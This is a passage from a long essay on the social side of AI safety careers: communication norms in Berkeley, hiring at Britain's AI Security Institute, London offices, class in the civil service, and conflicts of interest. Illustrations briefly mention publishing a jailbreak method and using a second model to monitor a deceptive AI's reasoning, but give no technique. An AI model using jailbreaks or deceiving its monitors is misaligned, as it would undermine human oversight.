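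Specialists in any subject write mostly with one another, so none of this proves that hiring caused the separation. Many of these authors work at universities far from the hubs, where no employer will ask about the Sequences. Academic supervisors can also narrow a field. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, mostly academics, and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least, and several junior researchers had advisers who discouraged studies with human participants or saw little value in them. One doctoral student planned to include the questions they cared about while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research.

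The field has also benefited from its separateness. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world, shedding academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Shared reading let them move past the basic questions, and they would have got little done if they had needed to defend their interest in human-level AI at every meeting. The separation is also incomplete. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a 2026 sociology conference, maps collaborations in AI safety and finds that people with ties to both universities and companies connect the two.

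One strength of academia is that people who don't share your assumptions check your work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked at ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their own limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. This was a very small pilot with one reader, and Navaie is now working on a larger sample. If the pattern holds, a mistake that most of the field shares could last a long time.

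Eric Drexler, one of the field's early thinkers, believes that researchers assume without examination that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive, although no AI has been through the evolution that gave animals those traits. He says this assumption "approaches dogma".

Drexler may be wrong, but a newcomer could read everything on gergo's list, agree with him, and then meet a hiring manager who wonders how much they would argue on the job. In an interview, someone who understood an argument and rejected it can look much like someone who never understood it. A manager can tell them apart by asking the candidate to explain the argument as its supporters would, and then to say where it goes wrong.

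## How direct are people expected to be, and how freely do they disagree?

The 2022 guide for visitors to Berkeley warned that many effective altruists there are also rationalists, and can be so direct and open that they seem rude to people who aren't used to it. Rationalists have spent years writing posts about how they think people should ask for things, admit doubt and disagree. A small set of interviews from 2023 suggests that people in Berkeley often fell short of these ideals, mostly by keeping quiet.

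### Asking, guessing and telling

In 2007 a man wrote to a blog because he and his wife didn't know how to refuse somebody who had asked to stay in their apartment. Andrea Donderi replied that the couple and the person asking were following different customs, according to Mother Jones' *Askers vs Guessers* (2010). In *ask culture*, people may request anything but accept that the answer may be no. In *guess culture*, they use shared expectations to judge how a request will be received, and make it only if they are fairly sure of a yes.

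The idea reached LessWrong at the end of 2010 in *Ask and Guess*, written by a habitual guesser who had missed opportunities for fear of seeming greedy. The writer suggested asking anyway when refusals are common, when handling requests is somebody's job, or when saying no is very easy, as it is with most online messages. An email to a researcher about a possible project usually meets at least two of these conditions.

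Several readers defended guessing. One argued that people in guess cultures usually infer what others want from cues, which looks like guesswork only to outsiders who can't read them. Another described how asking can go wrong when one person has power over the other. A boss asks everyone to work unpaid overtime, and staff are free to refuse. The few who agree look keen, so others start agreeing too, and eventually anyone who refuses looks uncommitted. A research mentor who asks a fellow to come in on Saturday could easily cause the same problem, because the fellow will soon need a reference.

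In *Tell Culture*, a 2014 LessWrong post, Logan Strohl proposed a third custom, in which people say what they want and think, and how much it matters to them, and listeners treat this as information without feeling bound to comply. A visitor might tell a friend that they would like to stay with them because it would be fun and save money, but that they have other options and would rather use those than be a nuisance. Strohl argued for this custom because other people can't read your mind and may not think to ask.

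Strohl also suggested getting out of a conversation by saying, "I'm beginning to find this conversation aversive, and I'm not sure why." One reader said that hearing this would make them search everything they had said for their mistake. Another preferred it to a polite excuse, which would leave them with even more to work out. Strohl stressed that tell culture requires a great deal of honesty, because nobody can safely take people at their word if they sometimes claim not to mind when they do.

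Few people seem to have seriously tried what Strohl's post proposed. *Reveal Culture*, a later reply, guessed that tens of thousands had read the post but at most a thousand had let it guide how they dealt with each other. A newcomer to Berkeley who states every preference may therefore puzzle people there too.

### Agreeing to be blunt

Someone who declares Crocker's rules gives other people permission to say things in the most informative way, however unpleasant, and takes responsibility for their own reaction. According to LessWrong's *Crocker’s Rules*, the argument for the rules is that people often keep quiet about disagreements because voicing them is unpleasant, and bad decisions then go unchallenged.

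People who adopt Crocker's rules allow others to be blunt with them. They can't impose the rules on a discussion, and they should still be tactful with anyone who hasn't adopted them.

Some people adopt Crocker's rules only for a limited time. Kuhn, in *I declare Crocker’s Rules today*, invited blunt feedback through an online form that closed on a Wednesday night. *Crock, Crocker, Crockiest* describes a meetup exercise in which participants wear markers, such as coloured bandanas, and change them during the evening. These arrangements make it easy to stop. A new fellow would find it much harder to opt out if everyone else on the team had declared Crocker's rules, because refusing might look like admitting they couldn't take criticism.

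*Double crux* is a method from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree look for one belief that is a crux for both of them and on which they also disagree.

Suppose Ana wants to publish a method for tricking AI models into ignoring their safety training, and Ben doesn't. They talk it over and find that Ana expects the companies to fix the weakness within a month of publication, while Ben expects it to take a year. Each would change their mind about publishing if they came to believe the other's estimate. They can now look up how long the companies took to fix similar weaknesses. CFAR counts the conversation as progress even before they look, because Ana and Ben have agreed on what the decision depends on.

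People usually waste effort in arguments by guessing which beliefs matter to their opponent and hiding the weak points in their own position. CFAR thinks they would get further by volunteering what their own view rests on, since nobody else knows it as well. But it says both people have to want the truth and feel emotionally and socially safe with each other. An invitation to discuss underlying reasons "sounds like a trap" to someone who is already angry. A job candidate isn't safe, because telling an interviewer exactly which belief their opinion depends on also shows the interviewer where to attack it.

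### Putting a number on it

People in the field often give a percentage for how likely they think something is. Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a list of guidelines for discussion, recommends this partly because words are ambiguous. Members of one group agreed that there was "a very real chance" of some outcome, but private interviews afterwards showed that one had meant 20% and another 80%. Sabien also points out that confident speakers win people over whether or not they are right, which tempts everyone to sound surer than they are.

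Gregory Lewis goes further in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020). Lewis thinks people should give their exact best guess and then say how firm it is. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, but expect that figure to move by six percentage points after another five hours' work. If the forecaster rounds 12% down to 10%, any calculation that multiplies by the rounded figure will be off by a sixth.

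In the forecasting research Lewis cites, everyone's predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them into seven bands. Rounding to the nearest 10% detectably reduced accuracy only for the best forecasters. Lewis suspects it slightly reduced the others' accuracy too, but a newcomer who says "about one in ten" loses little accuracy by rounding.

Precise figures can mislead people who don't share the custom. One reader of Lewis's post remarked that a man in a pub who heard "12.4%" would assume he was talking to an expert. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes research in which members of the public trusted a figure less, as they should, when its source stated the uncertainty in numbers, but trusted the source no less. This supports the second half of Lewis's advice, which is to say how firm the guess is, though it doesn't show that people are wrong to think a decimal point usually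 signals expertise.

### Blunt and supportive discussion

Other posts are about how hard people should attack one another's ideas. In *Conversational Cultures*, Ruby (2018) contrasts "combat" with "nurture". In a combative discussion, each side defends its own view and attacks the other's as strongly as it can. Ruby learned to do this at an Orthodox Jewish school in Australia, where pairs of students argued over passages of the Talmud for hours each week. The attacks help the group discover which arguments hold up. They also imply respect, because people don't bother to refute someone whose intelligence they dismiss.

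In a supportive discussion, people make clear that they value the speaker before they raise an objection, because people who feel judged tend to stop talking or refuse to change their minds. A manager who spots mistakes in a new employee's budget might thank him for the late nights, mention what he got right and then ask him to talk her through two of the columns. Supportive discussion also lets people voice doubts they can't yet explain, though Ruby admits that it takes more effort and social skill.

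Ruby's best example comes from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. At an early meeting at the RAND Corporation, Ellsberg was the youngest person present, and his job was to take notes. When he offered an opinion anyway, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg took this as an invitation to join in, though someone else might have concluded that note-takers should keep quiet.

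*Combat vs Nurture Cultural Genesis*, Ruby's follow-up, attributes the difference to what listeners already believe. A blunt remark sounds friendly to people who feel welcome, see the speaker as roughly an equal and regard bad ideas as a normal part of the work. Newcomers usually have the least reason to believe any of this, so the same remark can encourage an established researcher and silence a new one, even if the speaker treats them alike.

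*Combat vs Nurture & Meta-Contrarianism*, a reply from another LessWrong writer, says Ruby thought that Bay Area rationalists were mainly supportive. The visitors' guide gives a different impression, but both may be right, because people can be very open about what they want and feel while being gentle about each other's ideas. Nobody has counted how many people behave this way. A reader of Ruby's follow-up said that most social life is neither combative nor supportive, since people who hear something they think is idiotic just smile and change the subject.

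### One objection put three ways

Suppose a senior researcher plans to catch a deceptive AI model by having a second model read its reasoning. A new fellow realises that the two models were trained on nearly the same data, so the second might miss what the first is hiding. She could raise this in several ways, and how the researcher interprets her will depend on how direct he is used to people being.

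| What the fellow says | What he may hear if he is used to blunt debate | What he may hear if he is used to hints |
|---|---|---|
| "This won't work. The two models will have the same blind spots." | A clear objection from someone who takes the plan seriously | An attack on him in front of his colleagues |
| "I may be missing something, but I wonder whether the models could share some blind spots." | A minor doubt that can wait | A serious objection from someone with good manners |
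| "How different is the second model's training data?" | A request for a fact | A warning that the plan has a flaw |

If she asks the question and he is used to blunt debate, he may tell her that about a tenth of the data is different and carry on. She decides that he doesn't listen to criticism, and he never realises that she was criticising anything. If she makes the blunt statement and he is used to hints, he may remember her as arrogant when another organisation asks him for a reference, even if he has fixed the flaw.

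She could also follow the rationalists' own advice and say that, because of the data, she sees a 60% chance of a shared blind spot serious enough to defeat the plan. She might add that she hasn't read his earlier paper and could easily change her mind after reading it. He would then know how serious the objection is, what it rests on and how firmly she holds it. This is probably the most useful version for someone who knows the custom, though others may wonder where she got the 60%.

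Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson offered a general explanation of such choices in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*, which they first published in 1978 and based on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language. They argued that people everywhere want others to approve of them and also want to be left free to act. An objection threatens both wishes. They expressed the size of the threat as

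W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers this kind of act to be. The larger W is, the more indirect people tend to be. The terms have no units, so nobody can calculate W for a real conversation, but the formula does help to explain the fellow's difficulty. In her first week she barely knows the researcher, and he can affect her career, so D and P are both high. After a summer of lunches with him, D will be lower and she can be blunter at less risk. A fellow who works remotely and sees him for an hour a week will take longer to reach that point. Crocker's rules amount to one listener's attempt to reduce R, but they leave P where it was.

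More indirect requests aren't always more polite, however. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka asked Hebrew and English speakers to rate ways of making a request. They rated hints as the most indirect, but conventional questions such as "could you...?" as the most polite. She argued that hints are less polite because the listener has to work out what the speaker wants. The study didn't test objections, but if they behave like requests, the fellow's question about training data might be less polite than her hedged statement.

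Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper later published *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989), which compared how students worded requests in several languages. Speakers of Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew were the most direct, speakers of Australian English were the least, and speakers of German and Canadian French were in between. But conventional questions were common in every group, and people worded their requests differently depending on the situation. The students also wrote down what they would say, and they may speak differently in real situations.

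Nationality is an unreliable guide to how direct someone will be. Gino Eelen, in *A Critique of Politeness Theories* (2001), objected that politeness research tends to treat a culture as if all its members followed the same rules. The comments under *Ask and Guess* support this objection. One reader, who had grown up in a strong guess culture, needed years to get used to a technical university full of askers. The same reader had dated someone at college from an equally "guess" background. One came from a family of Hispanic immigrants and the other from upper-class New England, and each knew that the other was sending signals but couldn't read them. An interviewer may therefore learn more about how a candidate will disagree from the candidate's family and profession than from their nationality.

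### From a habit to a test

After a year of unsuccessful drafts, Sabien wrote the guidelines by listing a dozen people who seemed unusually good at communicating and noting what they did differently from everybody else. The list includes Yudkowsky, Strohl and Oliver Habryka, who ran the Lightcone office. Sabien claims that these people do what the guidelines recommend at least ten times as often as the general population.

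Much of the advice is sensible and would improve most meetings. It asks people to separate what they saw from what they concluded, and to give others a chance to restate a point they first put badly. But a standard based on how a dozen admired writers talk, most of them well known in one community, will favour people who already talk like them. One LessWrong reader compared the post to a sign put up in a shared garden without permission, which regulars would know they could ignore but newcomers would assume they had to obey.

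The guidelines don't tell employers to use them in hiring, but a manager might do so without noticing. If a candidate says "I'm about 70% confident, and my crux is whether the companies cooperate", a manager from the same community may hear a careful thinker. A civil lawyer who says something is true "on the balance of probabilities" may sound vague to that manager, even though the phrase means more than 50% likely and the lawyer may have thought just as hard.

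An interviewer can test candidates' thinking separately from their style by asking each one how sure they are and what would change their mind, questions the lawyer can answer well.

### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley tried to find out how freely people there spoke. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30 others, most of whom were somewhat involved in AI alignment. The visitor then wrote 23 short portraits based on about ten people, mostly under names from Shakespeare, choosing some because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising. The subjects checked the text and, months later, said whether they still agreed with it.

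The questions were about social pressure, alienation and difficulty in speaking up, so they were bound to produce complaints. FTX's collapse three months earlier had also left many people in the movement distrustful. The portraits are good evidence that these worries existed in Berkeley, but they don't show how common the worries were.

"Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoided asking stupid questions. He had come to find mentors and collaborators, and feared that they would dismiss him if he seemed dim, so he mostly kept quiet and occasionally said something sophisticated. The visitors' guide had told newcomers not to hesitate to ask about jargon, because people were often happy to explain. That was probably true, but it wouldn't have helped Hamlet, who was worried about what people would think of him for asking.

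"Adrian" found that the community liked only certain unusual ideas. People at parties would happily discuss the end of the world, but gave him odd looks when he brought up global consciousness or moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. He liked to think in parables and free association, but before posting anything on LessWrong he rewrote it with citations and explicit arguments because he expected readers to dismiss it otherwise. "Cato" kept half-formed ideas private because other people's first instinct was to tear them down. Supportive discussion is meant to help with this, but Cato only sometimes found someone willing to try it.

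Friendship made some disagreements harder to voice. "Othello" suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might be anything from insignificant to disastrous for civilisation. He said nothing, because he wasn't sure and raising it would have been unbearably awkward. "Taurus" had doubts about Anthropic's deal with Google for computing power, but hid them from friends who worked at Anthropic because he didn't want them to wonder whose side he was on and thought he might apply for a job there himself. Another short-term visitor to the Bay Area wrote that at nearly every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office as the writer. When work and social life overlap this much, a remark at a party can easily reach an employer.

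"Brabantio" avoided giving opinions on AI policy because people would assume he held a whole cluster of other views. He evidently didn't expect them to "decouple", which means judging a claim on its own, apart from what it might imply or whom it might help. *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a healthy community needs at least some places where people can do this.

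"Thurio" had left an AI organisation whose management he considered terrible. When people asked about it, he said only that the leadership was weak, since he might need work in the same small field again. His caution is understandable, but a newcomer who didn't know him and asked around before accepting a job there would hear this mild version and might take the post. He would probably tell a close friend what he really thought.

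"Romeo", who had come for an AI safety programme, felt in his first week that he had finally come home. He had spent years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, and now he was surrounded by people who did care and who talked the way he did. He may have enjoyed the same customs that made Hamlet nervous.

"Valentine" got lucky. He ran into an established professional, made a good impression and was invited to an after-hours office party, which he hadn't known existed as a kind of event. There he talked to several prominent alignment researchers, who gave him ideas that might help his research. He compared the experience to a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next event. Hamlet might have met the same person but said too little to be invited.

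When the visitor checked back, the interviewees stood by 11 of the portraits, felt more strongly about three, had weakened their support for six and had withdrawn it from three. Hamlet and Thurio had softened, and Brabantio had withdrawn his statement. Adrian, Cato, Romeo and Valentine hadn't changed their minds, and Othello felt more strongly than before. Taurus had become less worried about speaking frankly to friends, but not to more distant acquaintances.

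Six of the portraits dealt with holding back in professional settings, and interviewees weakened or withdrew five of them. They may have found by then that speaking up was safer than it looked. If so, the fear mainly affects people in their first months, when they are also looking for mentors. Or they may have had second thoughts about making their complaints public. There is no way to tell from the portraits which explanation is right.

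### Since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the Berkeley interviews, although the field has grown a lot. People still use the old vocabulary, and a LessWrong commenter linked to *Ask and Guess* as recently as June 2026, but that doesn't show whether people disagree more freely than they used to.

The field's growth could have made people either more or less direct. People who arrive from government or information security bring other customs with them and may never have heard of Crocker's rules. Far more fellows also now compete for the good opinion of a limited number of mentors, which gives each of them more reason to hesitate before disagreeing. Impressions of LessWrong conflict too. One reader thought the site had become much softer and more welcoming, while another called it a miserable place to post and said that writers hedge because they fear attack.

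The fellowships could find out fairly easily whether fellows withhold objections from their mentors. MATS already surveys its former fellows, and could use an anonymous survey to ask current ones whether they had withheld an objection in the past month and why.

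## Does London work differently from the Bay Area?

The AI Security Institute, one of London's main AI safety employers, is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). British law normally requires departments to choose staff on merit after a fair and open competition. Staff at the companies and nonprofits that do most of the hiring in the Bay Area are free to ask their friends to suggest candidates. The formal rules should therefore make London easier for a newcomer without connections.

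### Employers, offices and the train to Oxford

The institute can offer researchers access to leading AI models before their release. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that this access would continue after a White House hold. Google DeepMind and the growing London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI compete for many of the same people.

Several smaller organisations share the London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA, a member office in Shoreditch. It opened in September 2023, according to *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues. By early 2025 LISA housed Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and several programmes for new researchers, including MATS, LASR, Pivotal and the four-to-five-week machine-learning course ARENA. A second office, LEAH, has 25 desks in central London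 for students and professionals whose projects relate to effective altruism.

Oxford and Cambridge are close enough to London for a day trip, and people regularly travel between the three cities. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs an office in Oxford, Trajan House, where everyone can eat lunch in the same cafeteria. *Trajan House current goals and updates* invited people to work there for a few days or weeks in June, after EA Global London, so someone who had flown in for the conference could stay and keep meeting people over lunch. GovAI, which used to work from Trajan House, tried offering desks and networking events in a new London office in 2025.

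Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes Britain as gaining influence through its AI safety organisations, but these are closely tied to those in Berkeley. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, among LISA's trustees. MATS and Astra also place fellows in both hubs, so a newcomer they reject loses a way into both.

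### How the government chooses

In an ordinary civil service competition, the department advertises the job and publishes the criteria. A panel scores each application and interview against those criteria, usually from 1 to 7, and offers the job to the highest-scoring candidate.

The AI Security Institute's hiring process is fairly flexible. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. Other applicants also have two to four interviews and sometimes give a presentation. They don't have to describe their experience in the "situation, task, action, result" format that many civil service interviewers expect, so people from outside the civil service have one less convention to learn.

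In one advertisement for researchers, the AI Security Institute listed 12 things it would assess, including research engineering, interpersonal skills and knowledge of AI safety research. Context therefore counts here too, but applicants know this in advance and can study for it. A list like this would probably have helped the applicant who understood a rejection from Open Philanthropy only after going to a conference.

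The jobs are also easy to hear about. One vacancy, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, appeared on an effective altruism opportunities board with 60,000 subscribers. Anyone can subscribe, though people in the movement are more likely to know about the board.

Endorsements should matter less at the institute than at a nonprofit, because a panel that sticks to its criteria can't award points for a friend's praise. But a friend who works there can still explain what a good answer sounds like. Open competition also doesn't always bring in outsiders. Markson (2025), in *Civil service appointments down by 38%*, reported that 74% of the people appointed to the most senior externally advertised jobs across the Civil Service in 2024–25 were already civil servants.

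Nationality and residence can rule out people whom a Berkeley nonprofit would consider. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. For other roles, applicants need Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. A Kenyan who already has the right to work in Britain could apply for a policy job, but an American on a work visa generally could not.

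Some jobs also require security vetting, in which officials check whether someone's background makes them a risk. The two lower levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten, which networking cannot shorten. In *Expression of Interest*, the institute's cyber team states a "strong preference" for people eligible for the lowest level. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, asked applicants for a job requiring the highest level to give their nationality at birth and confirm that they had lived in the country for ten years.

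### Jobs outside open competition

The government can also hire people without an open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments and secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff.

In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission that the specialists it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the two organisations then tried "class approvals", which let the institute make several appointments within agreed limits without seeking permission for each one. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored the results. Only people whom several employers want can insist on being hired that quickly.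 One of the career changers interviewed in 2026 spent eight months applying for a single job.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people who joined the institute this way between April and October 2025. All had 24-month appointments with senior pay. They included the heads of testing and alignment, but also research and software engineers. The true number of exceptions is probably higher. According to *Exceptions*, the list leaves out names withheld for confidentiality, and departments can make most less senior temporary appointments on their own authority. DSIT's *Response* to questions about its use of exceptions since July 2024 says that many of the recent ones were for technical staff at the institute.

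According to the Civil Service Commission, exceptions made up about 7% of appointments across the Civil Service in 2024–25 (4,498 of 60,544). The institute's share may well be higher, but these figures don't include its total number of hires.

A department can record a hire as an exception even if it advertised the temporary job and tested everyone in the same way. The Commission counts secondments as exceptions even if the department held an open competition for them. But a secondment is of little use to someone who has no employer to lend them. Neither the list nor the rules show how the 15 people heard about their jobs.

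I think the institute is probably easier for a stranger to get into than an employer that asks friends for names, because it tests even the people it hires by exception, and a regulator monitors its hiring. This advantage is least certain for well-paid technical jobs, where the institute has used exceptions most. It could settle the question by publishing how many of those recruits answered an advertisement and how many it approached itself.

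### Where people live and meet

Few people have described the social side of AI safety in London, and nobody seems to have interviewed people there as the visitor to Berkeley did in 2023. The best available accounts come from organisers of effective altruism groups, where most members don't work on AI safety.

*Effective Altruism London Landscape*, which its author marked as out of date in 2023, estimated that roughly 20 London homes each housed at least three people interested in effective altruism. If the average was four, about 80 people lived in these homes, when the local mailing list had 2,200. Perhaps 100 to 200 people came to events about once a month. The movement's organisations in London rarely held public events, so a newcomer could have gone to every social for a year and met hardly anyone who was hiring.

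By August 2024, around 200 to 300 people worked for such organisations in London. A local organiser described many small groups, each formed around a cause, a workplace or a hobby such as football or stitching, rather than one main community. Most people interested in effective altruism worked elsewhere, for example in hospitals, private companies or the Civil Service. In Berkeley, by contrast, a "surprising fraction" of the rationalist community works at the community's own nonprofits or closely connected ones, according to *PSA*, a post for people thinking of moving there.

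One visitor to London was surprised by how little there was for rationalists. In the Bay Area, the visitor had found it easy to get invited to something interesting every week just by showing up. They wondered whether Berkeley had started earlier, whether London lacked an organisation like Lightcone, or whether people in Britain were less weird. This is one person's impression, but it fits the organisers' accounts.

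Work and friendship overlap more inside the offices. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one organisation reports that its first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate whom someone there had met in the office. It also says that people at LISA can often refer one another to useful contacts in government and at AI companies. LISA collected these testimonials from satisfied members, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

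People must apply to join LISA, which has hosted talks by well-known figures such as William MacAskill. Other events are easier for newcomers to get into. Impact First's *London Effective Altruism*, a meetup for people new to the movement, drew 24 people and required only registration. In *Quarterly Review Co-working Effective Altruism London*, Paterson invites local effective altruists to spend a Sunday thinking about their goals at LEAH, a member office.

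People who work on AI safety in London probably live with their colleagues less often than those in Berkeley do. That leaves them more room for friends outside the field, but it makes the offices more important, because a newcomer is less likely to meet a research lead over dinner at home. Someone who spends every day at LISA in London may still have much the same experience as someone at Constellation in Berkeley.

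### Class, accent and sounding neutral

A newcomer who wants to work in government also has to cope with customs that have little to do with AI. In *Navigating the labyrinth* (2021), the sociologist Sam Friedman analysed a 2019 staff survey with 308,556 responses, from about two thirds of all civil servants. The survey included a question about what the main earner in the respondent's family did for a living when the respondent was 14. Friedman and four government researchers then interviewed 104 experienced and senior officials in four departments.

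| Group | From working-class families | From professional or managerial families |
|---|---|---|
| UK workforce | 39% | 37% |
| All civil servants | 34% | 54% |
| Civil servants in London | 22% | 66% |
| Civil servants in policy jobs | 19% | 70% |
| Senior Civil Service | 18% | 72% |

The interviews suggested some reasons for this. Officials got ahead partly because senior colleagues told them which jobs led to promotion, and these colleagues tended to help people from similar backgrounds. Successful officials also mastered what Friedman calls "studied neutrality". They spoke with the accent of the educated upper middle class, stayed calm and understated, and showed detailed knowledge of politics and culture whether or not the work required it. Interviewees thought this had little to do with ability. One woman from a working-class family put on an accent at the Treasury and spent most of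 a year wanting to leave. Of the 28 working-class women interviewed, 25 avoided mentioning their background at work.

A person's manner mattered most in policy jobs, where it is hard to tell good advice from bad. A minister can't check whether a recommendation will work, so they rely instead on whether the adviser sounds confident and measured.

The interviewees were volunteers, and people who felt held back may have been keener to take part. The survey also can't separate the effect of accent from that of geography, since two thirds of senior posts are in London and many people from poorer families can't afford to move there or don't want to. In *The civil service must do more to improve its socio-economic diversity*, Thomas reports hardly ever coming across the Latin jokes that some interviewees complained about, but still thinks the subject deserves serious attention.

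Nobody has repeated the study in AI safety, so applying it there is an inference. Its findings seem most likely to hold for policy staff. DSIT did not exist when Friedman did this research, but the government created it in 2023 largely from parts of two departments where 71% and 76% of staff came from professional or managerial families. Advice on preventing a disaster that may never happen is also very hard to check. The inference is weaker for the institute's engineers, because colleagues can test their code. Many of them may also come from abroad, and British listeners can't easily guess someone's class from a foreign accent.

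Berkeley's habits could be a handicap in Whitehall. One director told Friedman's team of "a general suspicion of people who are too passionate". An official who shares that suspicion may think that someone who casually puts the chance of human extinction at 30% lacks judgement. People in Berkeley may in turn hear the official's careful understatement as a failure to take the problem seriously. A policy researcher who deals with both groups has to learn to talk differently to each to seem sensible.

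### Rent, pay and visas

A room in a shared London flat cost around £1,000 (roughly $1,300) a month in 2025, compared with at least $1,600 near downtown Berkeley in 2022. London is probably cheaper, but by less than these figures suggest, because the London figure covers the whole city and a room within walking distance of LISA would cost more. The institute lets some staff work from government offices in other cities, such as Bristol and Edinburgh, although the vacancy on the effective altruism board required three days a week in London.

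Whether the rent is affordable depends heavily on the job. The AI Security Institute offered a research scientist £125,000 to £145,000, according to a copy of the advertisement on IT Jobs Watch, though only £68,770 of that was base salary and the rest was a "technical talent allowance". The institute's *People Adviser* post paid £33,015. A room at £1,000 a month would take about a tenth of the researcher's pay before tax, but more than a third of the adviser's. In early 2025, LISA advertised for a chief executive at £95,000 to £125,000, in a post by Fox, so the government was offering researchers at least as much as a nonprofit was offering its leader.

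At 2022 prices, a room in Berkeley would take about a fifth of an Astra fellow's stipend. The big AI companies in San Francisco pay far more than any of these employers. Constantin says their arrival in London has put pressure on British start-ups. It is probably also putting pressure on nonprofits that need the same engineers.

For foreigners, the visa can matter more than the rent. A British employer with a sponsor licence can apir for a Skilled Worker visa at any time of year. In 2025 the migrant or the employer had to pay a health surcharge of £1,035 for each year of the stay, on top of the application fee. The main American equivalent, the H-1B, has an annual cap, and most private employers have to enter a lottery for a place, though universities and some research nonprofits are exempt. In September 2025 the US government added a $100,000 charge for many new applications for workers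 abroad, initially for a year. Both countries change their fees often, so these figures may be out of date.

Britain and the United States each have a separate visa for exceptional people, the Global Talent visa and the O-1. Neither has a lottery, but applicants for both often need letters from established experts in their field. A newcomer whom nobody in the field knows will therefore find it harder to get the visa as well as the job.

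A researcher who comes from abroad to join the AI Security Institute on a 24-month appointment will usually need about two years in Britain to become eligible for the lower levels of vetting. Her contract could end just as she becomes eligible for her next job there.

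## What goes wrong when colleagues, housemates, funders and partners are the same people?

The friendships that help people get into AI safety can also make it hard for them to say no or complain once they are there. Suppose a new researcher rents a room in Berkeley from a more experienced researcher who also supervises her project, and one of his closest friends assesses applications for the fund that pays her. If her landlord asks her out and she says no, she risks losing not only her room but also a reference and next year's funding. He might never hold it against her, but she can't know that when she answers. If she moves out to be safe, she misses the dinners where people mention new projects.

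A community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism has written advice for people who hold this kind of power, often without noticing. They include managers, grantmakers, anyone whose opinion a grantmaker trusts, and anyone who can get a person into an office, a retreat or a party. The liaison's impression is that people under about 25 find it especially hard to say that something makes them uncomfortable. One senior woman who hugged people freely at work took a long time to realise that a junior colleague probably disliked it and hadn't felt able to refuse.

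Newcomers at lunch with senior people often feel they are in a job interview, and the liaison thinks they are often right. Others don't realise that anyone is forming a professional opinion of them. One reader of the advice, who had just started working full-time on an effective altruism project, was jarred to find that at some parties more than half the guests had a professional stake in it.

A complaint may reach the complainant's colleagues, housemates, funders and partners. *Doing EA Better*, a long 2023 critique of effective altruism, appeared anonymously because its writers feared for their careers, funding and access to the movement's spaces.

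### What conflict-of-interest rules can do

The usual rule is that people with a conflict of interest take no part in the decision. The liaison once advised two people who were considering a relationship. One of them worked for a main funder of the area the other hoped to enter. The funder's policy required the grantmaker to withdraw from any decision about the partner. The liaison also offered to help the junior person find other funders, in case they felt uncomfortable applying there.

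Recusal works less well in a small field. If an applicant lives with one member of a three-person panel and used to date another, both should step aside. The third member then decides alone about someone who matters to two colleagues.

Funders can also disclose the connection. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it stated that two OpenAI researchers were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director. Readers could take that into account when judging the grant, but the disclosure didn't help applicants who lacked such connections.

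Strict rules can hurt the junior partner. A grantmaker anxious to look fair may judge a partner's work too harshly, and an employer may refuse to hire anyone whose partner runs the organisation. Some people in polyamorous relationships have said they wouldn't feel comfortable applying to their partner's partner for funding. One forum commenter said they had never seen a woman get a job through an affair, but thought talented women lost opportunities because the men in charge were afraid of getting into trouble. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that an employer should have someone else assess the candidate before ruling her out.

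Two friends at different organisations may have no policy to follow, even if one might soon be reviewing the other's grant, so they have to make their own rules. One employee of the Centre has agreed with her husband that he will take any complaint about her employer through the same process as everyone else, and she has asked her colleagues not to assume that she will deal with his complaints at home.

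### Harassment and the replies to it

In *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, Alter (2023) reported that seven women connected to the movement told TIME they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within it. One said that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in a year to persuade her to join polyamorous relationships, and had shamed or pressured her when she wasn't interested. She had already argued on the movement's forum that men controlled most of the access to its money and opportunities. These are allegations, and seven accounts can't show how common such behaviour was.

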